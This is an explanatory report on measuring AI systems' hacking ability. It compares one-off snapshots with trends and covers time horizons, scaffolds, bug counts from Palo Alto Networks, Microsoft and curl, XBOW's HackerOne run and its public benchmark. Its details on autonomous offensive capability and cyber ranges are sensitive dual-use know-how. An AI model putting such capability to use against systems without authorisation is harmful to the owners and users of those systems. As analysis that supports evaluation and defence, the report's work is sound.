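# Snapshots and trends in the commercial measurement of AI hacking

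## What counts as a snapshot and what counts as a trend

Security companies, AI developers, universities and governments test how well AI systems can hack, that is, find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. Most of the results they publish are snapshots, meaning that each covers one system, on one set of targets, at one time, with no built-in comparison to earlier or later systems. A trend, or trajectory, is a series of results comparable enough to show how what AI can do has changed over time. Forecasters and policymakers mostly want trends, and people disagree about whether the snapshots could have supplied them.

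Two publications from the same week of May 2026 illustrate the difference between a snapshot and a trend. Palo Alto Networks, a large seller of security products, had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos and other new models to scan the code of more than 130 of its own products. Klarich (2026) reported in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* that the scans found 75 issues, which the company grouped into 26 entries for the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It usually has fewer than five entries a month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking task the best models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

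A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need. The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 16 minutes.

Palo Alto Networks could learn from the bug count that the new models could find flaws in its products, and enough of them to justify scanning everything, but not how much better these models were than last year's. The "usual month" reflects the company's earlier way of working, and nobody had run an older model over the same code with the same tools. A first full scan presumably also finds flaws that had been there for years.

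AISI's estimate does describe the pace of change, and a record of results over time can help answer questions that a single test can't, such as how far freely downloadable models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. That comparison requires saved results for the older models. But the doubling time doesn't help a company decide which of its products to patch, and AISI warns that its evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

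### Models, scaffolds and kinds of test

The models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A model cannot run a command on a computer by itself, and XBOW (2026) calls it "a brain without a body." It needs a scaffold (some sources write "harness"), the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next one. The loop ends when the model succeeds, gives up or uses up its token budget, the cap on how much text it may process in one attempt, measured in word fragments called tokens.

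Elicitation is the work and computation that testers spend on getting a model to show the best it can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, meaning the instructions, tools and structure around it, without changing the model itself. Its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the effort spent on elicitation, though people often quote it as the model's own.

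The targets differ just as much. In a penetration test, a system's owner gives testers permission to attack it and report what they managed to do. The test is called black-box if the testers don't have the source code and white-box if they do. Either way, the system is usually real, and nobody knows beforehand how many weaknesses it has.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task removes that uncertainty. Its designer plants a weakness and hides a string of text, the "flag", behind it. Retrieving the flag solves the task, so a computer can grade it. CTF tasks are less realistic, though, because many of them mainly require one clever step in a small, self-contained program.

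A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company network without active defences, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

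### Who does the measuring

Security vendors test models because they build products on them. XBOW, which sells penetration tests that AI agents carry out on their own, began publishing results early, and two of its publications give impressive snapshots. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) describes how the company had outside testing firms write 104 new CTF-style tasks to compare its product with human professionals. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) counts the vulnerabilities that XBOW's agents submitted over two years to HackerOne, a platform where companies receive bug reports. It also cites an assessment that took a senior tester 40 hours and the agents 28 minutes.

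Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial evaluator that tests AI models in cooperation with their developers. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* says that the firm has $80 million in funding and millions in annual revenue, and that OpenAI cites the firm's evaluations in the documents it publishes with new models. AI labs also have their own testing teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* says that team's mission is to speed up coordination on AI safety by producing evidence of emerging risks.

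Academics tend to contribute individual experiments and public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that anyone can run. A Stanford group tested an AI agent called Artemis alongside ten human researchers on one of the university's networks, and it did better than nine of them, according to Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025).

Other organisations measure AI systems for the sake of safety. The British government established AISI in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 leading systems. METR, a research non-profit, developed the time-horizon method, first for software tasks. Lyptus Research, a very small group in Sydney, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten professional security practitioners. According to its funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Lyptus Research received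 $73,000 in grants for that study, overspent and ran out of money.

The groups overlap a lot. Irregular's partners include the UK government as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI recruits from industry and academic labs. Lyptus Research got its grants on the recommendation of Joel Becker, who works at METR. British and American government evaluators used ExploitBench, a benchmark from two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, as one of their tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). So "commercial" and "safety-motivated" describe why someone ran a test and kept it going, but they are poor guides to who employs whom and worse ones to the quality of the work.

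### Conditions for reading a series as a trend

If a published success rate climbs from 20% to 60% in a year, the cause could be better models, but it could also be easier targets, a better scaffold, a bigger budget, luck or selective publication. A series counts as a trend to the extent that its makers have ruled out the other explanations.

Measuring a trend requires either keeping the tasks the same or linking the old ones to the new. The same tasks work only for a while, because tests become saturated, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one model from another. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a complaint from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives saturation as one reason for early confusion over whether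 Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Once a test is saturated, its makers must write harder tasks and link the new scale to the old with an anchor, a model or task that appears in both series.

The scaffold should stay the same too, unless someone measures its effect separately, such as by running an old model in the new scaffold. Irregular keeps a fixed set of private tasks. According to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models scored near zero on the hardest tier until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. But the scaffolds changed along with the models, and Irregular credits a mixture of better reasoning, training data and tooling. Performance on those tasks did improve, but the curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

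Testers also have to state the effort and preferably hold it constant. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task for its time horizons, although it uses up to 100 million on its ranges and acknowledges that the lower cap understates what models can do. Kummer's *ExploitBench* describes nine models working on 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, each with the same limit of 300 turns. Testers also have to state exactly what they tested. Part of the confusion over Mythos Preview arose because two versions of very different strength had that name.

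Tests need to be repeated because a model's results vary from run to run, which makes a score from one attempt per task noisy, and because showing a trend requires testing new models as they come out. HackerOne compared three models using the same prompt and tools, and a single verdict out of 38 separated the best from the worst. The comparison was well controlled, but it is still a snapshot because it has no earlier or later results for comparison. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) comes closer to a trend. The American government contractor reissued its ranking of models as attackers in an addendum that included newly tested models, and left the original findings unchanged as a baseline.

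The last condition, that publication should not depend on the result, is the easiest to overlook. A vendor that tries a new model and sees no improvement has little reason to write a blog post about it, so a curve assembled later from published posts will mostly reflect results that showed improvement. Safety-motivated evaluators have this problem too, because they test unreleased models only with the developers' permission. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

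Few series meet all of these conditions fully, and it makes more sense to ask how far each one does.

A trend shows how fast a capability is growing, but to set policy, a government or company also needs to know at what level to act. A capability threshold is a level, set in advance, that triggers safeguards or other action. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. AISI's doubling time is not tied to any such threshold, and the institute says its evidence does not show when AI will reach one.

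### The disagreement

One view is that the scattered commercial results could have added up to a trend. Its defenders can argue that some companies had always produced more than snapshots. XBOW takes open-source applications with known vulnerabilities, freezes them at the vulnerable version and runs its agents against them with each new model, which XBOW (2026) calls "a consistent and realistic way to compare models over time". XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) describes evaluations of many models between January and July 2026, using this method and others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor on the same version of one benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor solved 34.

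Less tidy evidence may also be useful when there is enough of it. Irregular has argued that a public benchmark, XBOW's first place on HackerOne's leaderboard, a real espionage campaign and its own private tasks all support the same conclusion, though a sceptic could dismiss any one of them. On this view, what was missing was a way to combine such results mathematically, which is not that difficult. In June 2025 Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus Research, estimated a first doubling time for AI hacking by fitting one statistical model to results from five benchmarks.

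The opposing view is that the long-run series was a distinct contribution of people worried about AI safety. Its proponents can also cite Peters, who joined the measurements into a series for a reason that no customer was paying for. Peters (2025) writes in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that the purpose of such a plot is "legibility": a policymaker can understand that a model completes a six-minute task half the time, and can then ask what it would take to reach an hour or a day.

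These series also require choices that make little commercial sense. A vendor wants the strongest system it can build, so it keeps improving the scaffold and uses whatever budget improves results. AISI limits its models to a plain scaffold and a low budget cap so that this year's results can be compared with last year's. Somebody also has to pay experts to do the tasks while being timed. These choices put hacking results in the same unit as METR's results for software, whereas there is no obvious way to convert a miss rate on XBOW's frozen applications into a solve rate on Irregular's private challenges.

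The two camps disagree about how closely the companies' own repeated tests meet the conditions for a trend, and about whether anyone without a safety motive would have bothered to combine the results into one. They need not disagree about whether the companies measured well, since a vendor can run an excellent test and have no interest in a doubling time.

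## Targets that change: live software, bug counts and a public benchmark

Many of the best-known results on AI hacking come from live software, meaning products and websites that people use and developers keep changing. Results on such targets are persuasive but hard to compare with later ones. When developers learn of a bug, they fix it, so the next model searches a program without that bug.

Suppose a program contains 60 flaws that are easy to find and 40 that are hard. One model finds the 60 easy ones, and the developers fix them. A better model comes out a year later. It would have found the 60 easy flaws and 15 hard ones in the original program, but now it finds only the 15 hard ones. The count has fallen by three quarters even though the models have improved.

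Other changes push the count up. Developers add new code with new bugs, and companies that invite outsiders to test their systems sometimes let them attack more targets. Because the total number of flaws is unknown, nobody can convert a count into a success rate.

### XBOW on the HackerOne leaderboard

XBOW tested its agents on CTF tasks and open-source programs before entering them on HackerOne. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says it entered them to answer people who asked how the agents would do in black-box tests of real systems. The agents ranked first in the US by June 2025 and, according to Waisman's *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025), first worldwide for the second quarter.

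HackerOne ranks participants by reputation points. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a participant gains 7 points for a report that the company accepts as valid and loses 5 for one that it closes as not applicable. If the company pays a bounty, the participant gets another 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with that company's average. A participant can therefore climb a long way by reporting minor bugs, since four valid reports with the smallest bounties earn 68 points, while one with an exceptionally large bounty earns 57.

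XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. By the time it published its account, companies had fixed 130 of the bugs and accepted another 303 as valid, mostly in programmes that acknowledged the problem but took no further action. Another 208 reports were duplicates, 209 were classed as informative, 36 were not applicable, and 158 were new or awaiting review. Those numbers don't fit XBOW's statement in the same post that programme owners had confirmed every submission. A report that wasn't accepted wasn't always wrong, though, because many of the informative ones came from programmes whose rules excluded a kind of flaw that other programmes could accept.

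The agents looked for bugs on their own, but people did some of the work before and after the search. HackerOne has hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so XBOW's staff built a system that scored them by features such as login forms, visible protections and the technology in use. The staff worked out the programmes' rules partly by hand, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners. Automated checks then tested each finding, for example by sending a browser to the page to see whether the injected code ran. XBOW's security team reviewed the reports before submitting them, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools requires.

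A rank therefore reflects staff, money and choice of targets as well as skill. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins says tools like XBOW deliver volume but not yet much business impact. XBOW's own figures are somewhat more favorable, since companies rated a third of its submissions from the previous 90 days as high or critical and most of the rest as medium. XBOW's founder also told CyberScoop that the agents cost more to run than they earned. After complaints about comparing a company with individual hackers, HackerOne split the ranking into individual researchers and "AI-powered collectives", as its *Hacking in the Age of AI* describes.

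HackerOne leaderboard ranks would be hard to turn into a time series. XBOW kept changing its agents as it climbed, and in August 2025 it stopped pursuing the leaderboard because it considered that it had answered the question of whether an AI could match a human hacker. A year after XBOW's first place, FireCompass, another company with an AI penetration tester, reported second place on HackerOne for April to June 2026. A rank depends on the competition, so the lower place doesn't show that AI had become worse. In *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* (2025), Prins was already urging every security researcher to work with AI. If all the participants get better tools, their ranks can stay the same.

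The climb did provide evidence unavailable from a laboratory task, because companies accepted hundreds of reports about their own systems. The findings included a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks VPN product that affected more than 2,000 hosts.

### Bug counts in 2026

In 2026 several companies reported how many bugs the newest models had found in their own code. For Palo Alto Networks, the size of the increase depends on the unit counted. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the 75 flaws from the company's big scan with a usual 5 to 10 a month, an increase of between 7.5 and 15 times. Klarich counted catalogue entries, which gives an increase of more than five times. A critical blogger, flyingpenguin (2026), found 23 entries rather than 26 in the company's advisory feed, and three of those concerned a product line from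 CyberArk, a subsidiary whose flaws the company had said it was leaving out.

Each model found flaws that the others missed, so the total of 75 doesn't measure any one of them. At first about 30% of the candidate bugs were false alarms, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, and that share dropped as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. The company has since begun to rescan everything using what it learned. The second count could be lower because the products have fewer bugs, or higher because the instructions are better, so neither result would show whether the models had improved.

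The count also doesn't show how much the models missed. Eight days before it announced the 75 flaws, the company disclosed a critical hole in its firewalls that attackers were already using. As flyingpenguin points out, the company did not credit AI with finding it.

In the same week, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported that a new system built on several models had helped researchers find 16 vulnerabilities, four of them critical, in the parts of Windows that handle networking and authentication. Nobody can repeat that search on the same terms once the bugs are patched. But Microsoft had also tested the system on fixed sets of known bugs. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft’s New AI Bug Hunter Finds 16 Windows Vulnerabilities*, it rediscovered 96% of the bugs that Microsoft had confirmed in one Windows component over five years and 100% in another, and found all 21 bugs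 planted in a private test driver.

Microsoft could begin to measure a trend by running next year's system over the same old code and comparing the results. The component with a score of 100% couldn't show any improvement, and newer models' training data may include descriptions of the old bugs.

Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites and applications, had Mythos Preview search more than fifty of its code repositories but chose not to benchmark it against earlier models. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a clean comparison was difficult because Mythos Preview was "a different kind of tool doing a different kind of work", so it was more useful to describe what the model could do. The model stood out for its ability to combine several small flaws into one serious attack, then write and run code to prove that the attack worked.

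That reason is only partly convincing. Cloudflare had run other leading models in the same scaffold, and those models found a fair number of the same bugs but fell short at linking them together. Cloudflare could have published how many bugs each model found and how many attacks it completed. If the older models had completed none, a ratio would be meaningless, but the zeros would still be a good starting point for a series. A description was enough for Cloudflare's purposes, which were to learn how to use the model and what to defend against.

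### Repeated searches of curl

Several AI systems, one after another, have searched for vulnerabilities in curl, a free program and library for transferring data. Curl runs on billions of devices, and its maintainers, rather than the AI vendors, decide which reports describe real vulnerabilities.

In May 2026 curl's maintainers received a report from a Mythos search of about 178,000 lines of the project's code. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, concluded that the hype around Mythos was mainly marketing. He also gave a good reason not to compare its count directly with those of earlier AI tools, which had prompted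 between two and three hundred bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. The first of those tools had "many more and easier bugs to find".

Mythos had not found all of curl's remaining vulnerabilities. curl's June release fixed 18, a record for the project. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) credits the security company AISLE with six of that year's vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the code since 2001. The additional discoveries were partly due to greater effort, because Stenberg's verdict on Mythos had "unleashed a wave of research", according to AISLE (2026).

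Much the same happened in August. Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that AISLE then sent in 29 reports and that curl's maintainers soon accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

Fort works for AISLE, but the maintainers made the decisions. Stenberg had also posted the zeros before AISLE had its result, so AISLE could not have chosen the baseline to flatter that result. This is good evidence that Mythos had missed real bugs, but weaker evidence about which system is better, because AISLE had searched curl before and nobody had matched the two systems for effort or instructions.

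Anthropic's own results on curl were one confirmed vulnerability in May, none in August and five in November, but the rise from none to five can't be attributed to a change in the model. The last five came from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service reported 45 vulnerabilities and that the maintainers considered 36 of them ordinary bugs. He doesn't think Anthropic officially discloses which model the service uses. The code had also changed a great deal, since the project typically merges more than 300 changes in three or four weeks, and the maintainers had adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability. The stricter definition would have lowered the November count, while new code could have raised it.

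Yet curl is also a strong argument for live targets. In May 2026 Stenberg was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were also better than ever. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, whereas it had published 188 in its whole history up to May. No CTF task could have revealed that workload, or that nearly all the flaws were minor. And as Fort argues, a bug that nobody has found can't be in a model's training data.

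Those numbers form a rough time series, because much the same people judge reports about the same project each year. The series reflects better models, more people using them and more press attention, so it doesn't isolate what the models can do. The combined effect may be more useful to a policymaker who worries about overworked maintainers.

### XBOW's public benchmark

A benchmark with planted flaws avoids many of these problems, at least at first. Outside firms designed and wrote XBOW's 104 challenges to cover a list of vulnerability types that XBOW supplied. Each challenge is a small web application in a container, which packages the program with the software it needs. Only a working attack reveals the flag. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) counts 26 categories of weakness in the set.

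In 2024 XBOW gave five professional testers 40 hours to solve as many challenges as they could. de Moor reports that the most senior tester, who had more than twenty years of experience, solved 85% and the runner-up 59%. Together the five solved 87.5%. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The system did better than all five testers on the easy and medium challenges, but the most senior tester did better than the system on the hardest ones.

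The 40 hours was an allowance for the whole set, so comparing it with 28 minutes doesn't provide an estimate of how long each task takes an expert, which a time horizon requires. XBOW's software can also work on many applications at once, which a person can't.

XBOW made the challenges public in November 2024. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, complained that the security industry was full of unsubstantiated claims and invited others to measure their products and models on the same tasks. XBOW was proud of its score and wanted competitors to show theirs, a motive that had little to do with safety. Many competitors have since reported their scores.

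Shannon, an AI penetration tester that reads source code, solved 100 of the 104 challenges. FireCompass reports that its agent also solved 100 on the first attempt. pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) gives three very different scores for one agent.

| Source | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| de Moor, for XBOW | 85% | Black-box; challenges new and unpublished |
| Shannon | 96.15% | White-box; hints removed from the source code |
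| FireCompass | 96.15% | Black-box; original descriptions; first attempt only |
| FireCompass | 100% | As above, with retries on the four failures |
| pwnkit | 43.3% | Unrepaired copy; 39 challenges that did not build count as failures |
| pwnkit | 69.2% | Same run; only the 65 challenges that built |
| pwnkit | 87.5% | Repaired copy; any success across 74 runs with varying settings |

The two scores of 96.15% come from different tests. Shannon's agent could read each application's source code, from which its makers had removed the comments, file names and variable names that gave the weakness away. FireCompass' agent worked without the source code but with the original challenge descriptions. Shannon's documentation warns that its score isn't comparable with the earlier 85% results. FireCompass' score rose from 96% to 100% only because its agent got further attempts at the four challenges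 it had failed. Much of the apparent progress from 85% through 96% to 100% could come from the changes in access and retries.

Retries can raise a score a lot. If an agent solves a challenge with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.4, that is 92% for five attempts and more than 99% for ten. The developers of pwnkit found that a single success can be misleading. Their agent solved a difficult challenge, then failed it the next afternoon with the same model and settings.

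### Repairs, contamination and saturation

The benchmark has also changed with age. In April 2026, pwnkit's developers tried to build all 104 challenges from XBOW's public copy, and 39 failed. In 36 of those cases, the container tried to download old Linux packages from an address that no longer had them. Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 challenges before they could run the full set.

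The same run of pwnkit's agent scores 43.3% if the broken challenges are counted and 69.2% if they are left out. The agent's 87.5% comes from a repaired copy of the benchmark, but it also pools the successes of 74 runs, so the repairs account for only part of the increase. Most of the repairs take one line and leave the security weakness unchanged. Scores could still be compared if everyone used the same repaired copy, but vendors use different ones, and some have also altered the applications' source code. Others leave out challenges. Dhakal and colleagues note that the developers of the research system Red-MIRROR tested it on a selection of 50.

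Publishing the challenges led to contamination, meaning that a model or its makers may have seen the test beforehand. In 2024 XBOW could guarantee that no model had been trained on the challenges. When it released them, Waisman asked AI developers to keep them out of their training data and included a canary string, distinctive text that helps developers recognise and remove the files. But other people's articles about the challenges may not contain that string. Dhakal and colleagues put a new random flag into every challenge. This prevents a model from repeating a memorised flag, but the model may still have memorised how the challenge works.

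Vendors can also tune their products to a public test. The Shannon documentation explains each of the four failures and lists a planned fix, such as teaching the agent the payload encoding that one challenge required. These are sensible improvements, but a later score of 104 out of 104 would be weaker evidence of how the agent handles an unfamiliar application.

The scores are also close to saturation. If an agent solves 100 challenges, a better one can show an advantage on only the remaining four. If the 104 challenges are a sample of similar tasks, 100 successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 90% and 98%. Results also vary between runs. An agent tested by Dhakal and colleagues solved 70 challenges in each of two runs, but only 59 of them both times. With the newer GPT-5.5, an ordinary coding agent without special security features averaged 92%, so a vendor's 96% no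 longer stands out much.

The benchmark still made results easier to compare. Anyone can inspect the challenges, and a retrieved flag settles whether an attack worked. Because the code is public, outsiders could discover that a third of it had stopped building and work out what the scores meant. A single team can also use the benchmark to track progress. Dhakal and colleagues ran the same coding agent with three successive OpenAI models on one repaired copy, though they gave the newer models higher spending limits. To compare scores, separate vendors would have to agree on a common copy, the number of attempts and what the agent may see. Pwnkit's developers list seven questions for anyone who quotes a score, including which copy they used and how many attempts the agent had.

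## How much of a result comes from the model, the scaffold and the effort spent

A higher benchmark score doesn't show what improved, even if every vendor tests its product on the same copy of the benchmark. Between published results, companies often switch to a newer model, rewrite their scaffold and give their agents more time or money. The score reflects the combined effect of these changes, and the attribution problem is working out how much each one contributed.

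XBOW's success rate on a private set of hacking tasks rose from 25% to 55% over a few months in 2025. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) attributes the rise to combining two models in one agent, but better versions of the models also came out during those months. A forecaster would want to know which change mattered more, because a better model helps anyone who can buy or download it, including attackers, whereas a better scaffold helps one company until others copy it.

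### One change at a time on XBOW's benchmark

Dhakal and colleagues tried to separate the causes by running XBOW's 104 public challenges many times and changing one thing at a time. They used Codex, OpenCode and Pi, three ordinary coding assistants that let a model read files, write scripts and run commands but have no special hacking features. They ran every combination of agent and model twice, black-box and with a spending limit for each challenge.

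| Agent and model | Limit per challenge | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | $0.75 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | $0.75 | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | $0.75 | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 84 | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

With Codex as the scaffold, the average success rate was 67.3% for GPT-5, 79.8% for GPT-5.2 and 92.3% for GPT-5.5. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 therefore raised the rate by 25 percentage points, though the difference in spending limits may account for part of the gain.

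Dhakal and colleagues estimated what a specialised scaffold adds by comparing Codex's results with the published results of two hacking systems that used the same models. MAPTA divides the work between agents that coordinate, carry out and check an attack. It solved 76.9% of the challenges with GPT-5, 9.6 percentage points more than Codex. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, a memory and a method for searching possible attacks. It solved 85% with GPT-5.2, 5.2 percentage points more than Codex.

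The 9.6 and 5.2 points are less certain than the 25, because Dhakal and colleagues didn't run the two specialised systems themselves. Those two figures also depend heavily on the choice of baseline, which was Codex, the strongest of the three ordinary agents. Against OpenCode, which averaged 53.4%, MAPTA's lead would have been more than 23 points. Codex also spent over twice as much per pass as OpenCode, so part of its advantage came from greater effort.

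A specialised scaffold can also save money. MAPTA cost about $0.21 per challenge, compared with $0.27 for Codex with GPT-5. But when Dhakal and colleagues gave Codex two sets of extra security advice, the average number of challenges it solved fell from 70 to 61 with one set and 64 with the other, and its costs rose.

How much a scaffold contributes also depends on the model inside it. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a very small, 1.2-billion-parameter model on a program of about 550 lines containing nine planted bugs. Their full system found all nine. Without the hand-written search patterns, the prepared attack inputs and a step that corrected the labels, the same model triggered none of the bugs and pointed to only two of the nine faulty lines.

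This is an extreme case, since the researchers had adjusted the system to those nine bugs over five versions and conventional software tools did nearly all the work of finding them. Still, reporting "nine out of nine" as the model's score would have been almost completely wrong.

Stronger models seem to need less help from scaffolds. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for research on AI penetration testing, reports that researchers gradually replaced complicated early scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved. If that continues, vendors' scores should move closer to those of ordinary agents, and it will become easier to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. But the evidence is mixed. Riegler and colleagues cite an experiment on 89 command-line tasks in which the same model solved from 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold.

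### Repeating an unchanged test

A difference between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. Pi solved 58 challenges in one run and 46 in the next, with nothing changed between them. That gap of 12 is larger than MAPTA's lead of 10 over Codex. Codex solved the same number of challenges in both of its runs, but 22 challenges changed from solved to unsolved or the other way round.

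Codex with GPT-5 solved 67.3% of the challenges in one pass and 77.9% in two, slightly more than MAPTA's published 76.9%. Two passes would have solved 89% if every challenge were equally likely to be solved, but the agent solves some nearly every time and others almost never. With GPT-5.2, two passes of Codex solved 88.5%, more than PentestGPT V2's 85%. A company could therefore match the specialised systems' coverage by running an ordinary agent twice, although two Codex passes with GPT-5 cost about $55 and MAPTA's whole run cost $21.

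In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used programming scaffolds and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On 45 difficult software repairs, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was best across the seven models.

The scaffold did make a real difference with some models. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than the simplest scaffold on the difficult repairs.

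Liu and Han tested only general scaffolds and no hacking tasks, so their results don't rule out a real advantage for MAPTA. But they do show how many tasks such a claim requires. With 445 tasks, Liu and Han could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, but with 45 they would have detected a 13-point difference only about half the time. XBOW's benchmark has 104 challenges, which is too few to be confident about PentestGPT V2's 5.2-point difference from one published score.

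Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, object to the obvious remedy of making everyone use the same scaffold, because any standard scaffold includes design choices that suit some models better than others. They also doubt that the scaffolds' effects would cancel out across many benchmarks.

Scaffold improvements are a serious problem for anyone who wants to pool vendors' snapshots into a trend in what models can do. If most vendors' scaffolds get better each year, adding more vendors won't remove that improvement from the curve. But a policymaker may want to keep it, since attackers use scaffolds too. The pooled curve would then describe whole systems, and its makers would have to label it that way.

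### Dollars and tokens

Dhakal and colleagues allowed GPT-5 to spend $0.75 per challenge and GPT-5.5 to spend $5, which complicates the comparison between the two models. To check whether the larger budget explained the gain, they counted only the challenges that GPT-5.5 had solved for $0.75 or less. There were 89, or 85.6% of the total.

Dhakal and colleagues don't specify whether those 89 come from one pass or from both together. If they come from one pass, the right comparison is GPT-5's 70, and about 18 of the 25 points remain at an equal spending limit. If they come from both, the right comparison is the 81 that GPT-5 solved at least once, and about 8 of the 17 points remain. The newer model is better for the same money either way, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Discarding expensive successes afterwards is also not quite the same as running the agent with a lower limit.

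GPT-5.5 used about 103 million tokens over two passes, compared with 184 million for GPT-5, but each of its tokens cost more. An evaluator who wants to hold effort constant must therefore choose between dollars, which are more relevant to what an attacker can afford, and tokens, which show how much work a model needed. Holding either constant does not correct for contamination, which may explain some of the improvement that remains at equal cost.

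### Two models in one conversation

XBOW's method of combining models, which Ziegler calls an "alloy", shows how much a company can gain without a new model. At every step of its loop, the scaffold chooses at random between two models. It presents all the earlier steps as the work of a single assistant, so each model continues the other's work as if it were its own.

Ziegler tested alloys on CTF-style tasks drawn from open-source programs, with at most 80 steps per attempt. In the published comparison, each model or alloy had two attempts at each task, and the task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 46.4% of the tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 solved 57.5%, and an alloy of the two solved 68.8%.

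Gemini and Sonnet had complementary strengths, but the gain came from mixing them within an attempt. When each model made one separate attempt, they solved 57.2% of the tasks between them, no more than Sonnet did with two attempts. Ziegler's explanation is that a hard task may require five good ideas, of which three come easily to one model and two to the other, so neither would get all five alone.

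The method has limits that fit this explanation. Alloys of two models from the same company did only as well as the average of the two, because the models were too similar. Combining a model with a much weaker one could produce worse results than using the stronger model alone.

The alloy scored 11.3 points higher than Sonnet did in two attempts, with the same number of attempts and limit on steps. This is a better estimate of the alloy's effect than the rise from 25% to 55%, which also includes the arrival of better models. An evaluator who tests one model at a time would miss this gain, and a reader who treats XBOW's overall scores as a record of model progress would mistake it for an improvement in the models.

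### GPT-5 in August 2025

The companies' best example of finding something that a developer's safety tests had missed is from the release of GPT-5. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 about as good at hacking as its predecessor, o3, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had tested both models on more than 100 public CTF tasks and five cyber-range scenarios. Neither completed any of the scenarios without hints.

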